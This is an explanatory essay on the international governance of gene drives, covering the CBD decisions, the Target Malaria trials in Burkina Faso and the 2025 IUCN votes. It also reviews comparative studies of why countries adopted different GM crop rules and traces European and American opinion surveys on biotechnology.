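In 2003 Austin Burt proposed targeting mosquito genes with natural genes, found in yeast and other microbes, that copy themselves by cutting DNA. The enzymes that do the cutting proved hard to redirect. In 2014 Kevin Esvelt and three colleagues proposed using CRISPR instead, which researchers can aim at almost any sequence by changing a short guide. They published before anyone had built such a drive in an animal, and a companion article called for public discussion and better regulation. Unlike the organisers of Asilomar, Esvelt wanted people to debate the ethics and politics before the experiments went ahead.

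In June 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that the evidence did not yet support releasing a gene drive into the environment. Their committee did support laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. It recommended testing in stages, with ecological risk assessment and public involvement.

At a conservation congress that September, 30 environmentalists and scientists, including Jane Goodall, signed a letter against using gene drives in conservation. In December, more than 160 groups called for a global moratorium at a meeting of the Convention on Biological Diversity in Cancún, Mexico. The Convention is a 1992 treaty that nearly every country has joined, though the United States has not. The Cartagena Protocol is an agreement under the Convention.

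The campaigners had some reason to expect success there. In 2000 the Convention's members had recommended against field tests of "terminator" crops, which would have been genetically modified to produce sterile seed. The recommendation was not binding, but no company ever sold the seeds. The group that coined the name "terminator" later became the ETC Group, which helped lead the campaign against gene drives.

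Governments in Cancún agreed on a way to connect gene drives to existing rules, but not on a moratorium. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decision COP XIII/17* (2016) notes that the Cartagena Protocol may also apply to living organisms made by synthetic biology, the broad heading under which the Convention discusses gene drives. ETC Group still counted the meeting as progress in *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016), nearly seven years after campaigners first raised synthetic biology under the Convention.

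The developers had organised too. In 2017 campaigners published emails showing that the Gates Foundation, a major funder of the research, had paid a public relations firm to recruit scientists for an online UN discussion of synthetic biology. Taking part was legitimate, but the arrangement gave opponents evidence for the accusation, familiar from the crop dispute, that interested parties were quietly influencing the experts.

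### The 2018 conditions

The Convention's members returned to the question in Egypt in November 2018. Their Decision 14/19 asks governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene drive organisms, even for experiments, only when:

- someone has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case;
- measures are in place to avoid or reduce harm, "as appropriate"; and
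- where appropriate, someone has "sought or obtained" the consent, or the approval and involvement, of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, in line with national circumstances and law.

Read literally, the phrase "sought or obtained" in the third condition would allow a release after a community had refused. The preceding paragraph, in the text published by InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties, says only that free, prior and informed consent "might be warranted". CBD Alliance's *Target 17* (2022), a position paper from a network of campaign groups, describes the decision as requiring consent for gene drives "at global level", but the conditions do not mention consent at that level.

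Opponents of gene drives presented the decision as a restriction on releases, while developers presented it as permission to continue under conditions. Both readings have some basis, because the decision rules out releases that fail its conditions but leaves each government to judge whether a release meets them, and nobody can enforce it. African governments played a large part in keeping out a moratorium. An African Union panel had recommended gene drive research against malaria earlier that year, and the African group resisted a ban at the meeting, although several African campaign groups wanted one.

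### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium led from Imperial College London, has worked in Burkina Faso since 2012. It planned to introduce modified mosquitoes in three steps: sterile males, then males that have mostly sons, and finally mosquitoes with a gene drive. The first two kinds would die out by themselves, so regulators and villagers could get used to the work before deciding about a gene drive.

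On 1 July 2019, after the national biosafety agency had approved the release and the village had agreed to it, the researchers released several thousand male mosquitoes in Bana. It was Africa's first release of GM mosquitoes. Some of the males carried the gene for sterility, and others were their unmodified brothers, included for comparison. The researchers marked the insects with coloured powder and recaptured as many as they could. The modified males died sooner and did not travel as far as their brothers. The trial was never meant to reduce malaria, and some critics objected that villagers were taking a risk, however small, for no benefit to themselves.

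The second step came on 11 August 2025, when Target Malaria released modified males without a drive in another village, again with official approval. The authorities sealed its laboratory within days. On 22 August the government ordered the project to stop all its work in the country and said it would have the samples destroyed.

The halt resembled the crop dispute in that campaigners had attacked the mosquitoes as dangerous and the project as foreign interference, and rumours had spread online. But the army officers who had run Burkina Faso since 2022 were also tightening their control of foreign-funded organisations that summer, including ones with no connection to genetics. The same project might have survived under a different government. Neither the treaty conditions nor the country's biosafety law caused the halt, since the biosafety agency had approved the release at least eleven days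 earlier.

### Two votes in Abu Dhabi

Two months later the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which compiles the Red List of threatened species, took up the question. Its more than 1,500 members include 92 states, government agencies, indigenous peoples' organisations and over a thousand campaign and conservation groups, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 IUCN World Conservation Congress* (2025). At their congress in Abu Dhabi, a motion for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species failed by one vote. A policy of judging synthetic biology case by case passed with 88% support.

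If roughly the same members voted each time, more than a third of them must have supported both proposals. The two positions are compatible, since a member could reasonably want a careful procedure for deciding on releases and also want no releases for now. The large majority for the policy is therefore weak evidence of how many members would approve of a particular gene drive.

The policy took longer to prepare than most. Representatives of 15 member organisations took a training course and spent a week producing 80 recommendations, and drafts later drew more than 800 comments (IUCN, 2025). The policy calls for precaution and for the free, prior and informed consent of affected communities, but does not rule out uses such as removing invasive species from an area. IUCN says that it neither supports nor opposes synthetic biology, and that most conservationists had been undecided, with small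 groups firmly on each side. This suggests that the crop dispute had not already settled everyone's view.

Neither vote could bind a government, but conservation agencies often follow IUCN's advice. If one member had voted differently, opponents would have had a moratorium to cite at later meetings.

### From Cali to Yerevan

The emphasis in the Convention on Biological Diversity itself had been moving from precaution towards helping countries use the technology. In 2022 its members set up a regular process to scan for and assess new developments in synthetic biology. Two years later, in Cali, Colombia, they adopted a decision that did not explicitly continue this process and called for a plan to build countries' expertise. At the same meeting, parties to the Cartagena Protocol, the Convention's biosafety agreement, welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive organisms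 case by case.

The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) welcomed this as a turning point. In *COP16* (2024), written for the campaign group Third World Network, Sirinathsinghji and Lim called the synthetic biology decision "disappointingly hollow", though they noted that some assessment would continue on a smaller scale. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by employees of the chemical company BASF, also describes a shift from precaution towards benefits. BASF, which developed the Amflora potato, has an interest in lighter rules, but opponents of the technology reported much the same shift, so the review's account is probably not just wishful thinking.

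The shift met resistance from both directions. At talks in Panama in October 2025, a small minority of governments blocked work on further risk guidance, according to Lim's *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (2025). Before the next round, in Nairobi in the summer of 2026, each side set out what it wanted from the plan to build expertise. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research argued in *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026) that countries needed the capacity to develop and benefit from synthetic biology more than they needed further assessments. Third World Network, in *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026), wanted the money and training to go first to regulation, risk assessment and rules on who pays for damage.

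The Nairobi talks did not resolve this framing contest over the word "capacity". The Convention on Biological Diversity's scientific advisers sent the full meeting a draft decision full of brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed on. Governments had yet to decide whether to "adopt" the plan or merely "take note" of it, whether to call it voluntary, and whether to mention the need for regular horizon scanning. The draft began with a reference to the 2018 decision, which suggests that negotiators meant to build on its conditions.

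The full meeting, in Yerevan, Armenia, ended on 31 October 2026. It adopted decisions on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of GM organisms, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Synthetic biology attracted little attention. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long guide to the results, has no section on it and describes conservation funding as the main source of disagreement. A decade earlier, at Cancún, synthetic biology had been one of the most heated topics.

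### What carried over from the crop dispute

Many of the rules and campaign groups in the gene drive dispute predated it. The Cartagena Protocol applies to any living organism with a new combination of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology, a process-based definition that negotiators wrote with crops in mind. A mosquito with an engineered gene drive meets that definition without any amendment, and it also meets the EU's definition of a GM organism. ETC Group and Third World Network, which had campaigned on GM seeds for years, took up gene drives as well, and GMWatch republished ETC Group's report from Cancún.

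The crop dispute may also have influenced the governments that would have to approve a release. Quemada (2022), in *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, argues that Europe's precautionary rules strongly affected how African countries treated GM crops and are likely to affect how they treat gene drives. Quemada thinks GM crops did badly partly because corporations introduced them and consumers saw no benefit, and advises drive developers to win trust by giving communities a real part in decisions. Quemada is sympathetic to the technology and describes GM crops' record favourably. Acceptance of modified mosquitoes without drives has not closely matched acceptance of GM crops. According to Quemada, Brazil, Panama and the Cayman Islands readily accepted large releases, while people in the United States, which has the largest area of GM crops, resisted them.

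Gene drives against malaria also lack several features that Quemada blames. Charities and public institutions pay for most of the work, nobody plans to sell the mosquitoes, and the drives could save hundreds of thousands of lives. Developers began consulting people years before they had anything to release, whereas American GM soybeans reached European shops before most shoppers had heard of them. African governments have the most to decide about gene drives, while the early decisions on crops came mainly from Washington and Brussels.

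Gene drives against malaria partly test the theory that people rejected GM food because it offered them nothing. If that were the whole explanation, a malaria drive should have met much less opposition. But many of the organised groups that had campaigned against herbicide-tolerant soybeans opposed it just as strongly. They often had additional reasons, since a drive, unlike a soybean, is meant to spread. The general public may respond differently.

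### What surveys have found

Few people have heard of gene drives, so survey researchers have to explain them first, and the answers partly reflect the explanation.

In the most informative American survey, published in 2019, Michael Jones and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,018 adults about drives in farming. They first described possible risks and benefits and two example targets, a fruit fly that damages berries and an insect that spreads a citrus disease. They then asked about support for different kinds of drive. Support was 22 percentage points higher, and opposition 19 points lower, when the drive's spread could be limited. Targeting a non-native rather than a native species raised support by 12 points. Whether the drive would remove the insects or only alter them made hardly any difference.

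About a fifth of the respondents looked for food with a non-GMO label. They were more likely than others to oppose gene drives, so some of the attitude to GM food seems to carry over. But even among them, more people supported than opposed drives with limited spread. A stigma on genetic modification as a whole should have led this group to oppose those drives too.

In a study published in 2020, Edy MacDonald and colleagues surveyed 8,199 New Zealanders about using gene drives against the rats, stoats and possums that kill native birds. About 32% supported the idea, 18% thought no one should ever use it, and the remaining half were undecided or wanted strict controls. The result is hard to apply elsewhere because New Zealand has unusually strict laws on GM organisms and an unusually popular campaign against these pests.

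In 2018, Pew Research Center asked 2,537 American adults about genetically engineering mosquitoes to limit their reproduction and so prevent disease. 70% called this "an appropriate use of technology" rather than "taking technology too far". Pew did not mention in its question that the change might spread through a whole species. Support might well have been lower if it had, given how much limits on spread mattered to respondents in the farming survey.

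None of these surveys covered the people most likely to live with the first drive. The closest evidence comes mostly from interviews. In 2010 John Marshall and colleagues reported that most of 80 people in Mali would accept modified mosquitoes if researchers could show that the mosquitoes were safe and reduced malaria. The sample was small and not representative, and the question was hypothetical.

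### Lock-in before the first release

Nobody had reported releasing an engineered gene drive into the wild by early December 2026, so the usual signs of lock-in, such as failed attempts at repeal, cannot yet exist.

The order of events fits the stigma argument better than it did for European crops. Campaigners called for a moratorium in 2016, and the treaty conditions followed in 2018. But it is unclear how much the campaign influenced those conditions. Even without it, governments would presumably have wanted a risk assessment for a self-spreading organism, and the campaigners did not get their moratorium. The Convention later emphasized guidance and expertise, which also suggests that the early arguments did not determine its approach. However, none of these decisions has been tested by an application to release a gene drive.

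The legal definition is a more likely example of lock-in. Negotiators chose it for crops in the 1990s, and it automatically brought gene drives under the Protocol before governments had considered whether rules for traded seed suited an insect that crosses borders by itself. The 2024 guidance added to this framework without replacing it, much as the EU added rules for edited plants. The Protocol does not give neighbouring countries a vote, but a framework designed for gene drives from the start might have.

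Releasing a gene drive could lock in a decision more firmly than any law. Governments can withdraw approval for a GM crop and farmers can stop planting it, but neither could recall a drive that had spread through a region's mosquitoes. Esvelt and colleagues proposed building a second drive to overwrite the first, but this would leave engineered genes in the wild population, and nobody has tested it outdoors.

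## Why countries chose different GM rules: comparative and statistical studies

A single country's history rarely shows which cause of its GM rules mattered most. In Europe, the beef crisis, the arrival of Green ministers and the supermarkets' rejection of GM ingredients all happened within about five years, and each could help explain the 1999 halt on approvals. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing countries, kinds of risk and individual votes.

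### Who gains and who can organise

The political scientists Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins argued in 2003 that European campaigners won because they could organise better than their opponents. An alarmed public supported them, and the threat of boycotts divided the companies, because food retailers could drop GM ingredients cheaply while seed companies had invested heavily in the crops. In the United States, farmers, seed companies and food manufacturers mostly stayed on the same side. Bernauer and Meins also pointed to the structure of the EU, which let strict governments keep their own restrictions. The wish for a single market then pulled the common rules towards those restrictions.

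The economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman give more weight to financial interests. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that biotechnology companies took 20–70% of the economic gains from GM crops and consumers 10–40%. Consumers' share came as slightly cheaper food, which few people noticed, so hardly anyone campaigned to keep it. The makers of pesticides that GM crops replaced had more to lose. Around 2000, sales of farm chemicals fell by about 10% as farmers spent more on seeds with built-in pest control. Many of these pesticide makers were European, while most GM seed companies were American.

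But several European chemical companies were developing GM crops themselves. Ciba-Geigy made the maize that three countries banned, and AgrEvo wanted to sell oilseed rape that tolerated the company's own weedkiller. Lost pesticide sales may explain why European industry supported the technology only weakly, but they don't explain why governments blocked crops that European companies were trying to sell.

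Zilberman and colleagues do give public opinion a role. They treat goodwill towards GM crops as a stock that rises and falls with the news and that both companies and campaigners try to influence. In California in 2012, about 80% of people at first supported compulsory labels on GM food. Opponents then ran adverts saying that labels would be costly, and voters narrowly rejected the proposal, which suggests that many people had no firm view.

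### Was Europe becoming more cautious about everything?

The political scientist David Vogel compared American and European rules on health and the environment, not only those on GM crops. He argues that American rules were generally stricter until the 1980s, and that the reverse was generally true afterwards. This counts against the idea that Europeans have always been more cautious. If he is right, the stigma on GM crops also mattered less, because Europe might have regulated them strictly without it.

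However, Vogel relied on prominent cases, which may not be typical. In 2005 James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues listed almost 3,000 risks, picked 100 at random, and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant average difference over the whole period and a modest shift towards greater European caution from about 1990, but for individual risks the most common pattern was no change. A general shift that small probably can't explain a five-year halt on approvals, so part of the explanation must be specific to GM crops, or at least to food.

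### Institutions, ideas and the public mood

Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer explain the different rules through a combination of economic interests, institutions and chance events such as the beef crisis. In Stephan's summary, they argue that early political decisions shaped what companies later wanted. For example, American farmers who had planted GM soybeans had a reason to defend lenient rules, while European food companies that had arranged GM-free supplies had less reason to want looser ones. International law did not bring the United States and the EU together. The United States relied on the WTO, which emphasises scientific risk assessment, and the EU relied on the Cartagena Protocol, which leaves more room for precaution.

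Zilberman and colleagues describe a similar theory by Johan Swinnen and others, in which a temporary scare leads to a strict rule, companies and consumers adapt to it, and they then resist loosening it after the scare has passed. This would be lock-in in the full sense. The theory fits the European laws of 2001 and 2003 better than the 1990 directives, which came before the food scares.

Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, focuses on ideas. A policy paradigm is a shared understanding of what a problem is and what counts as evidence about it. In the 1980s some European officials thought GM organisms were nothing new, while others thought them novel and risky. Skogstad attributes the success of the more cautious view partly to who held power. If the European Parliament rejected a law, ministers could overrule it only by a unanimous vote.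 A proposal in the Parliament for a five-year ban on some GM products failed by one vote. The biotechnology industry opposed special rules but was poorly organised.

Trade disputes later made the cautious view more popular. In 1998 the WTO ruled against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, and campaigners presented GM imports as another American attempt to force food on Europe. When officials and lobbyists negotiated the new laws, both sides settled for labels, though the compromise didn't satisfy either for long. Companies had learned that they could not dismiss public worries, and Greenpeace realised that labels might keep GM food off the shelves almost as well as a ban.

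Stephan thinks that accounts based on path dependence underestimate public opinion, which in Stephan's view determines how much freedom officials have. There is good evidence for this, but only from one episode. In the mid-1990s the drift towards American-style rules stopped, even though officials and major economic interests had been moving in that direction.

### How to measure strictness

To compare dozens of countries, researchers need to turn laws into numbers. Vigani and Olper (2012), in *GMO Standards, Endogenous Policy and the Market for Information*, scored the written laws of 60 countries as they stood in mid-2008. They gave points for six kinds of rule, added them up and divided by the maximum of 20. They report only each country's total, but their scoring rules imply the following points for the United States and Austria:

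| Kind of rule | Maximum | United States | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale or planting | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk assessment | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Labelling | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Tracing products through the supply chain | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Keeping GM and other crops apart | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Membership of international agreements | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **7 (0.35)** | **15 (0.75)** |

The EU average was 0.69. Japan scored 0.70, Canada 0.30 and Hong Kong, the most lenient, 0.10. Zambia and Zimbabwe scored 1.00 because a country that had declared itself GM-free automatically received the maximum score in the first five categories.

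The index is a better measure of how detailed a law is than of what it allows farmers to do. Farmers in Portugal and the Czech Republic were growing GM maize, yet both countries scored 0.75, the same as Austria, which had banned it. One reason is that detailed rules for keeping GM and non-GM crops apart count as strict, although farmers often cannot plant GM crops until such rules exist. Vigani and Olper note that several governments prevented planting by delaying these rules. The delay would have made those countries look more lenient on the index. In addition, 22 of the 60 countries belonged to the EU and shared most of their GM law, so the sample contains fewer than 60 independent decisions.

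### What predicts strict rules

Vigani and Olper then used regression, which estimates how the score changes with one factor while holding the others constant. They had complete data for 55 countries, and their model accounted for 73.5% of the variation in scores. The main results were:

- For every ten percentage points more that farm and food products made up of a country's exports to the EU and Japan, its score was about 0.03 higher. The link remained when they left out EU members.
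- Ten percentage points more land under GM crops went with a score about 0.07 lower.
- One percentage point more land under organic farming went with a score about 0.016 higher.
- Countries with strict environmental rules, or where political donations had more influence on policy, also tended to have stricter GM rules. Import tariffs and the level of democracy made no clear difference.

Private ownership of newspapers and television predicted stricter rules in rich countries and looser ones in poor countries. The estimated difference in score between a country with entirely private media and one with none is

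−3.487 + 0.397 × ln(income per person),

where ln is the natural logarithm and income is in dollars. This is zero at an income of about $6,600. At $40,000, ten percentage points more private ownership goes with a score about 0.07 higher, and at $2,000 with one about 0.05 lower. Vigani and Olper's explanation is that private media write for the largest audience. In rich countries that is consumers, who pay attention to frightening stories about food, while in many poor countries it is farmers. Without the media variables, the model accounted for only 59.1% of the variation.

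However, the model includes no direct measure of news coverage or public opinion. Rosa, de Faria and de Castro (2018), in *Political and Economic Determinants of Asynchronous Approval of New GM Events*, studied how far countries lagged behind one another in approving new GM crops between 2000 and 2015. The lag was shorter where more people used the internet. They attribute this to internet users being less exposed to the negative slant of traditional media. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study shows that news coverage changed anyone's mind about GM food.

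Other research supports the findings on trade and farming. In *Explaining International Differences in Genetically Modified Food Labeling Policies*, Gruère, Carter and Farzin (2009) found that countries growing GM crops tended to have looser labelling rules, while exporters to the EU and Japan tended to have stricter ones. The published version of the index study, *GMO standards, endogenous policy and the market for information* (Vigani and Olper, 2013), also accounted for the tendency of neighbouring countries to have similar rules. Its abstract still lists farming, institutions and the media among the main results, but no longer lists trade.

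### Which came first, opinion or law?

If the countries most hostile to GM food also had the strictest laws, that correlation alone would not show whether either caused the other. Hostile voters may have demanded the laws. The laws may also have made people hostile, since shoppers can take a compulsory label as a warning, and a ban prevents them from getting used to the product. A food scandal or a tradition of small farms could also have produced both the hostility and the laws.

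Vigani and Olper faced this problem with GM crops, because lenient rules encourage planting and farmers who have planted GM crops then defend lenient rules. They tried to isolate the farmers' influence on the rules by using the area planted with sorghum, dry peas, sunflowers and flax. Farmers can grow these instead of the main GM crops, but GM rules should not affect them directly. They found no clear sign that the rules' effect on planting had distorted their original estimate, although with only 54 countries the test could easily have missed one. Researchers would struggle to find a similar stand-in for public opinion, because most things that make people dislike GM food could also influence governments directly.

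### How European governments voted

Votes in the EU allow a fairer comparison, because every government votes on the same crop under the same law and with the same scientific advice. *How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement* (Mühlböck and Tosun, 2017) examines ministers' votes from 2004 to 2014. Ministers were less likely to support approval if their public was more worried about GM organisms. Green ministers were also more likely to vote against approval, while the votes of ministers from farmers' parties varied with the structure of their country's farming.

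Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015), in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*, analysed 118 ballots on 50 GM crops between 2003 and 2015. A country's identity best predicted its vote, and the crop's traits and intended use made no apparent difference. Stigma would produce this pattern, but so might a government's efforts to protect its organic farmers.

The votes had less effect on EU approvals, because deadlock left the decision to the Commission. Large countries such as Germany often abstained, which made it harder to block a crop but let ministers say they had not supported it.

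Governments also opposed crops by questioning the science. In *Political influences on biotechnology-based innovation for European agriculture*, Mastroeni, Mittra and Tait (2019) examined objections to two types of maize from the Swiss company Syngenta, a partner in their research project. For one, GA21, 43 of the 84 comments from European governments challenged the quality of Syngenta's studies or conclusions, and 36 of those 43 came from Austria and Germany. The researchers connect this with the two countries' long-standing opposition to GM crops. For the other, Bt11, however, Belgium made nine of the 17 challenges and Austria only one, so a country's general attitude did not reliably predict how often it would challenge the science.

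### How GM rules spread to Africa and Asia

Many governments in Africa and Asia wrote GM rules before most of their citizens had heard much about the subject. Zilberman and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Paarlberg's view that Europe influenced policy more in Africa, and the United States more in the Americas.

Rules spread partly through trade. *GMO Regulations, International Trade and the Imperialism of Standards* (Vigani, Raimondi and Olper, 2010) used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Countries with dissimilar GM rules traded less, and the estimated effect was four times as large once the model accounted for trade's influence on the rules. The researchers think this is consistent with large importers being able to "dictate" rules to developing countries. Gruère and colleagues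 similarly found that trade and regional influence affected labelling policy in developing countries more than consumers or environmental groups did, according to a summary by Inf'OGM, a French information service on GM organisms.

Food aid forced some governments to decide quickly. In 2002, during a food crisis in southern Africa, Zambia refused American GM maize, even if it was milled to prevent planting. The government cited possible health risks, and officials also worried about losing exports to Europe. Several neighbouring countries accepted milled maize.

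Development aid also paid for lawmaking. A United Nations programme helped more than 100 countries draft biosafety rules in line with the Cartagena Protocol, and the American aid agency funded a separate biosafety programme. The Protocol also lets governments consider social and economic effects, including those on small farmers, when they decide on GM imports. In an article for AgBioForum's *The Future of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2009), José Falck-Zepeda warned that considering these effects could delay safe and useful crops unless countries set clear rules for doing so.

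Ethiopia's Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher led African negotiators in demanding a strict treaty in the 1990s, when the EU was still lukewarm about one, so African governments did not simply adopt these ideas from Europe.

Foreign disputes could still affect a country directly. In 2012 Kenya banned imports of GM food after a French study reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the Kenyan cabinet lifted the ban only in 2022. In the Philippines, where farmers had been growing GM maize since 2003, Greenpeace and others sued over trials of a GM aubergine. In December 2015 the Supreme Court stopped the trials and struck down the country's GM rules, relying on the precautionary principle. The court set the decision aside seven months later because the trials had finished.

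### How much public attitudes explain

None of these studies separates how much of the difference between countries is due to opinion, how much to interests and how much to institutions. Vigani and Olper's model leaves 26.5% of the variation unexplained, but that figure isn't an estimate of the effect of opinion, because some of it reflects the crudeness of the index, and some of the influence of opinion may already be included under organic farming or environmental regulation.

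The evidence that public attitudes shaped GM rules is strongest in Europe, where they help to predict ministers' votes and helped to stop the move towards American-style rules in the 1990s. Worldwide, a country's own public opinion probably explains less than half of the variation in how strict the rules are, because export markets, the crops farmers already grow and EU membership explain so much of it. But European opinion also influenced rules outside Europe. An African government that restricts GM crops to protect its exports is partly responding to European shoppers, though this would appear in a regression as an effect of trade.

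## Opinion surveys on biotechnology since the 1970s

Comparisons between countries cannot easily show whether strict laws followed hostile opinion or helped to create it. Surveys that repeat a question over many years are more useful because they show when opinion changed, but the good series begin late. The most thorough early American survey is from 1986, and the first European one on biotechnology is from 1991. Both came after NIH had relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA, and neither can show how frightened people were in the 1970s.

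### American attitudes before GM food

The Office of Technology Assessment (1987), a research agency that served Congress, commissioned the 1986 survey. Louis Harris & Associates interviewed 1,273 adults between 30 October and 17 November, a few months after the White House published the Coordinated Framework. According to *Mixed views of biotech*, a short report in *Science*, 62% expected the benefits of science to outweigh the risks, up from 58% in a 1980 Harris poll.

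*Environmental Applications of Biotechnology*, a chapter of the agency's report, lists seven uses of genetic manipulation and the share of people who would approve of each if it posed no direct risk to humans. Approval was 96% for new cancer treatments, 87% for cures for genetic diseases, 87% for disease-resistant crops and 66% for larger game fish. People were much warier once the interviewers brought up risk, and 52% thought genetically engineered products were at least somewhat likely to seriously endanger people or the environment, though only 18% had heard of any such danger. Altered bacteria worried more people (68%) than altered plants and animals (47%), perhaps because the ice-minus dispute had been in the news.

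There was little sign of a stigma on gene splicing itself. Among people who had heard of it, 24% thought it morally wrong to use it to create hybrid plants and animals, compared with 26% for ordinary crossbreeding. Some people evidently disliked any interference of this kind, and 46% agreed with the Office of Technology Assessment's statement that "we have no business meddling with nature".

### European optimism falls and recovers

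The European Commission's polling programme, Eurobarometer, surveyed opinion on biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010, interviewing about 1,000 people in most countries each time. The last round, in February 2010, covered 30,800 people in 32 countries. In every round, interviewers asked whether biotechnology or genetic engineering would improve our way of life over the next 20 years, have no effect, or make things worse.

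The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), by George Gaskell and colleagues, turns the answers into an index:

100 × (optimists − pessimists) / (optimists + pessimists + those who expect no effect).

In the EU in 2010, 53% were optimists, 20% were pessimists and 7% expected no effect, so the index was 100 × 33/80, or about 41. The index excludes the remaining 20%, who had no opinion.

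| Optimism index | 1991 | 1993 | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | – | – | −11 | 2 | 25 | 22 | −7 |
| Denmark | 26 | 28 | 17 | −1 | 23 | 56 | 45 |
| France | 56 | 45 | 46 | 25 | 39 | 49 | 46 |
| Germany | 42 | 17 | 17 | 23 | 24 | 33 | 12 |
| Greece | 70 | 47 | 22 | −33 | 12 | 19 | 35 |
| Spain | 82 | 78 | 67 | 61 | 71 | 75 | 74 |
| United Kingdom | 53 | 47 | 26 | 5 | 17 | 50 | 50 |

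European support was already falling before the late 1990s, although accounts of the crop dispute usually date its collapse to those years. The index fell between 1991 and 1996 in 11 of the 12 countries surveyed in both years, and the 1996 interviews took place in October and November, when the first American GM soybeans were only just arriving. German optimism dropped by 25 points between 1991 and 1993, well before the beef crisis or the soybeans. The decline sped up in the late 1990s, and the index fell between 1996 and 1999 in 11 of the 14 countries with figures for both years.

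Optimism then recovered, and by 2005 the index was above its 1996 level in 14 of the 15 countries that were EU members in 1996. The slight fall by 2010 is harder to interpret, because interviewers had previously said "biotechnology" to half the sample and "genetic engineering" to the other half, but in 2010 they used both terms together.

Support for GM food did not recover in the same way. The next table shows the share of respondents who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, again excluding those with no opinion.

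| Support for GM food (%) | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |

Support for GM food fell between 1996 and 1999 in 13 of the 15 countries, and by 2010 it was below its 1996 level everywhere except Austria, where it had started very low. Across the EU in 2010, 23% of people wanted to encourage GM food, 61% did not and 16% had no opinion. The interviewers' introduction mentioned disease resistance, better food quality and faster growth but no risks, so it does not explain the low support.

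These figures fit poorly with the theory that GM food suffered mainly from distrust left over from the beef crisis. Trust in the biotechnology industry did return, rising 62 points between 1999 and 2010 on an index of trust minus distrust. Gaskell and colleagues concluded that Europeans had moved on from the crisis of confidence of the 1990s. If distrust of regulators and companies had been the main obstacle, support for GM food should have risen too. The scandals may still have started the opposition, but it no longer depended on them.

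### Medicine and food

Europeans accepted medical uses of biotechnology much more readily than GM food. In 2010, 68% approved of stem cell research and 64% of gene therapy. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because respondents could make their approval of the medical uses conditional on strict laws, while the question about encouraging GM food had no such option.

The change over time is better evidence. Mohorčich cites Gaskell's finding that opposition to medical biotechnology rose by only about 2.5 points between 1996 and 1999, while opposition to GM food rose by more than ten points in many countries. Whatever increased opposition to GM food in those years had little effect on opposition to medical biotechnology.

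The political scientist Ron Herring, as summarised by Mohorčich, attributes the difference in public attitudes to GM crops and recombinant drugs to involuntary exposure. Patients choose their medicines, but people may eat GM ingredients without knowing it, and the crops grow in the open. He thinks several common explanations fail, because ordinary people understand recombinant drugs no better than GM crops, large companies sell both, and drug regulators have also made tragic mistakes. The American survey of 1986 fits his account fairly well. When interviewers told people to assume no direct risk to humans, disease-resistant crops were as popular as cures for genetic disease, although more people felt strongly in favour of cancer treatments (75%) than of the crops (53%).

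People also distinguished between ways of modifying food. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 33% supported making apples resistant to disease by adding genes from another species, and 55% supported doing so by adding genes only from apples or plants that can cross with them. The second method had majority support in 24 countries, including Austria. The EU's 2026 regulation makes a similar distinction.

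### Has European worry about GM food faded?

EFSA's *2010 Eurobarometer survey report on risk perception in the EU* (2010) drew on a June 2010 survey of 26,691 people. Faunalytics, an animal-advocacy research group, reports in its summary, *Special Eurobarometer*, that 66% were very or fairly worried about GM organisms in food or drink. In 2019 the figure was 27%. Since then, supporters of GM crops have said that Europeans no longer care much about them. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours the technology, republished an article saying that concern had more than halved. GMWatch replied that people who believed this were deluding themselves.

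GMWatch's criticism of the statistics was reasonable. In 2010 interviewers asked how worried people were about each risk in turn, so a person could be worried about all of them. In 2019 they asked people to pick the topics that concerned them most from those they had heard of. Nearly any risk would score lower on the second question, so the difference between the two percentages does not show that concern fell.

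Rankings are a slightly better guide. GM organisms came fourth in 2010 and eighth of 15 topics in 2019. In Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), based on 26,370 interviews in March and April of that year, GM ingredients came ninth of 15, chosen by 25% of respondents. Pesticide residues came first, with 39%. But the lists of topics had also changed, and microplastics, which ranked fourth in 2025, drew some responses away from other topics.

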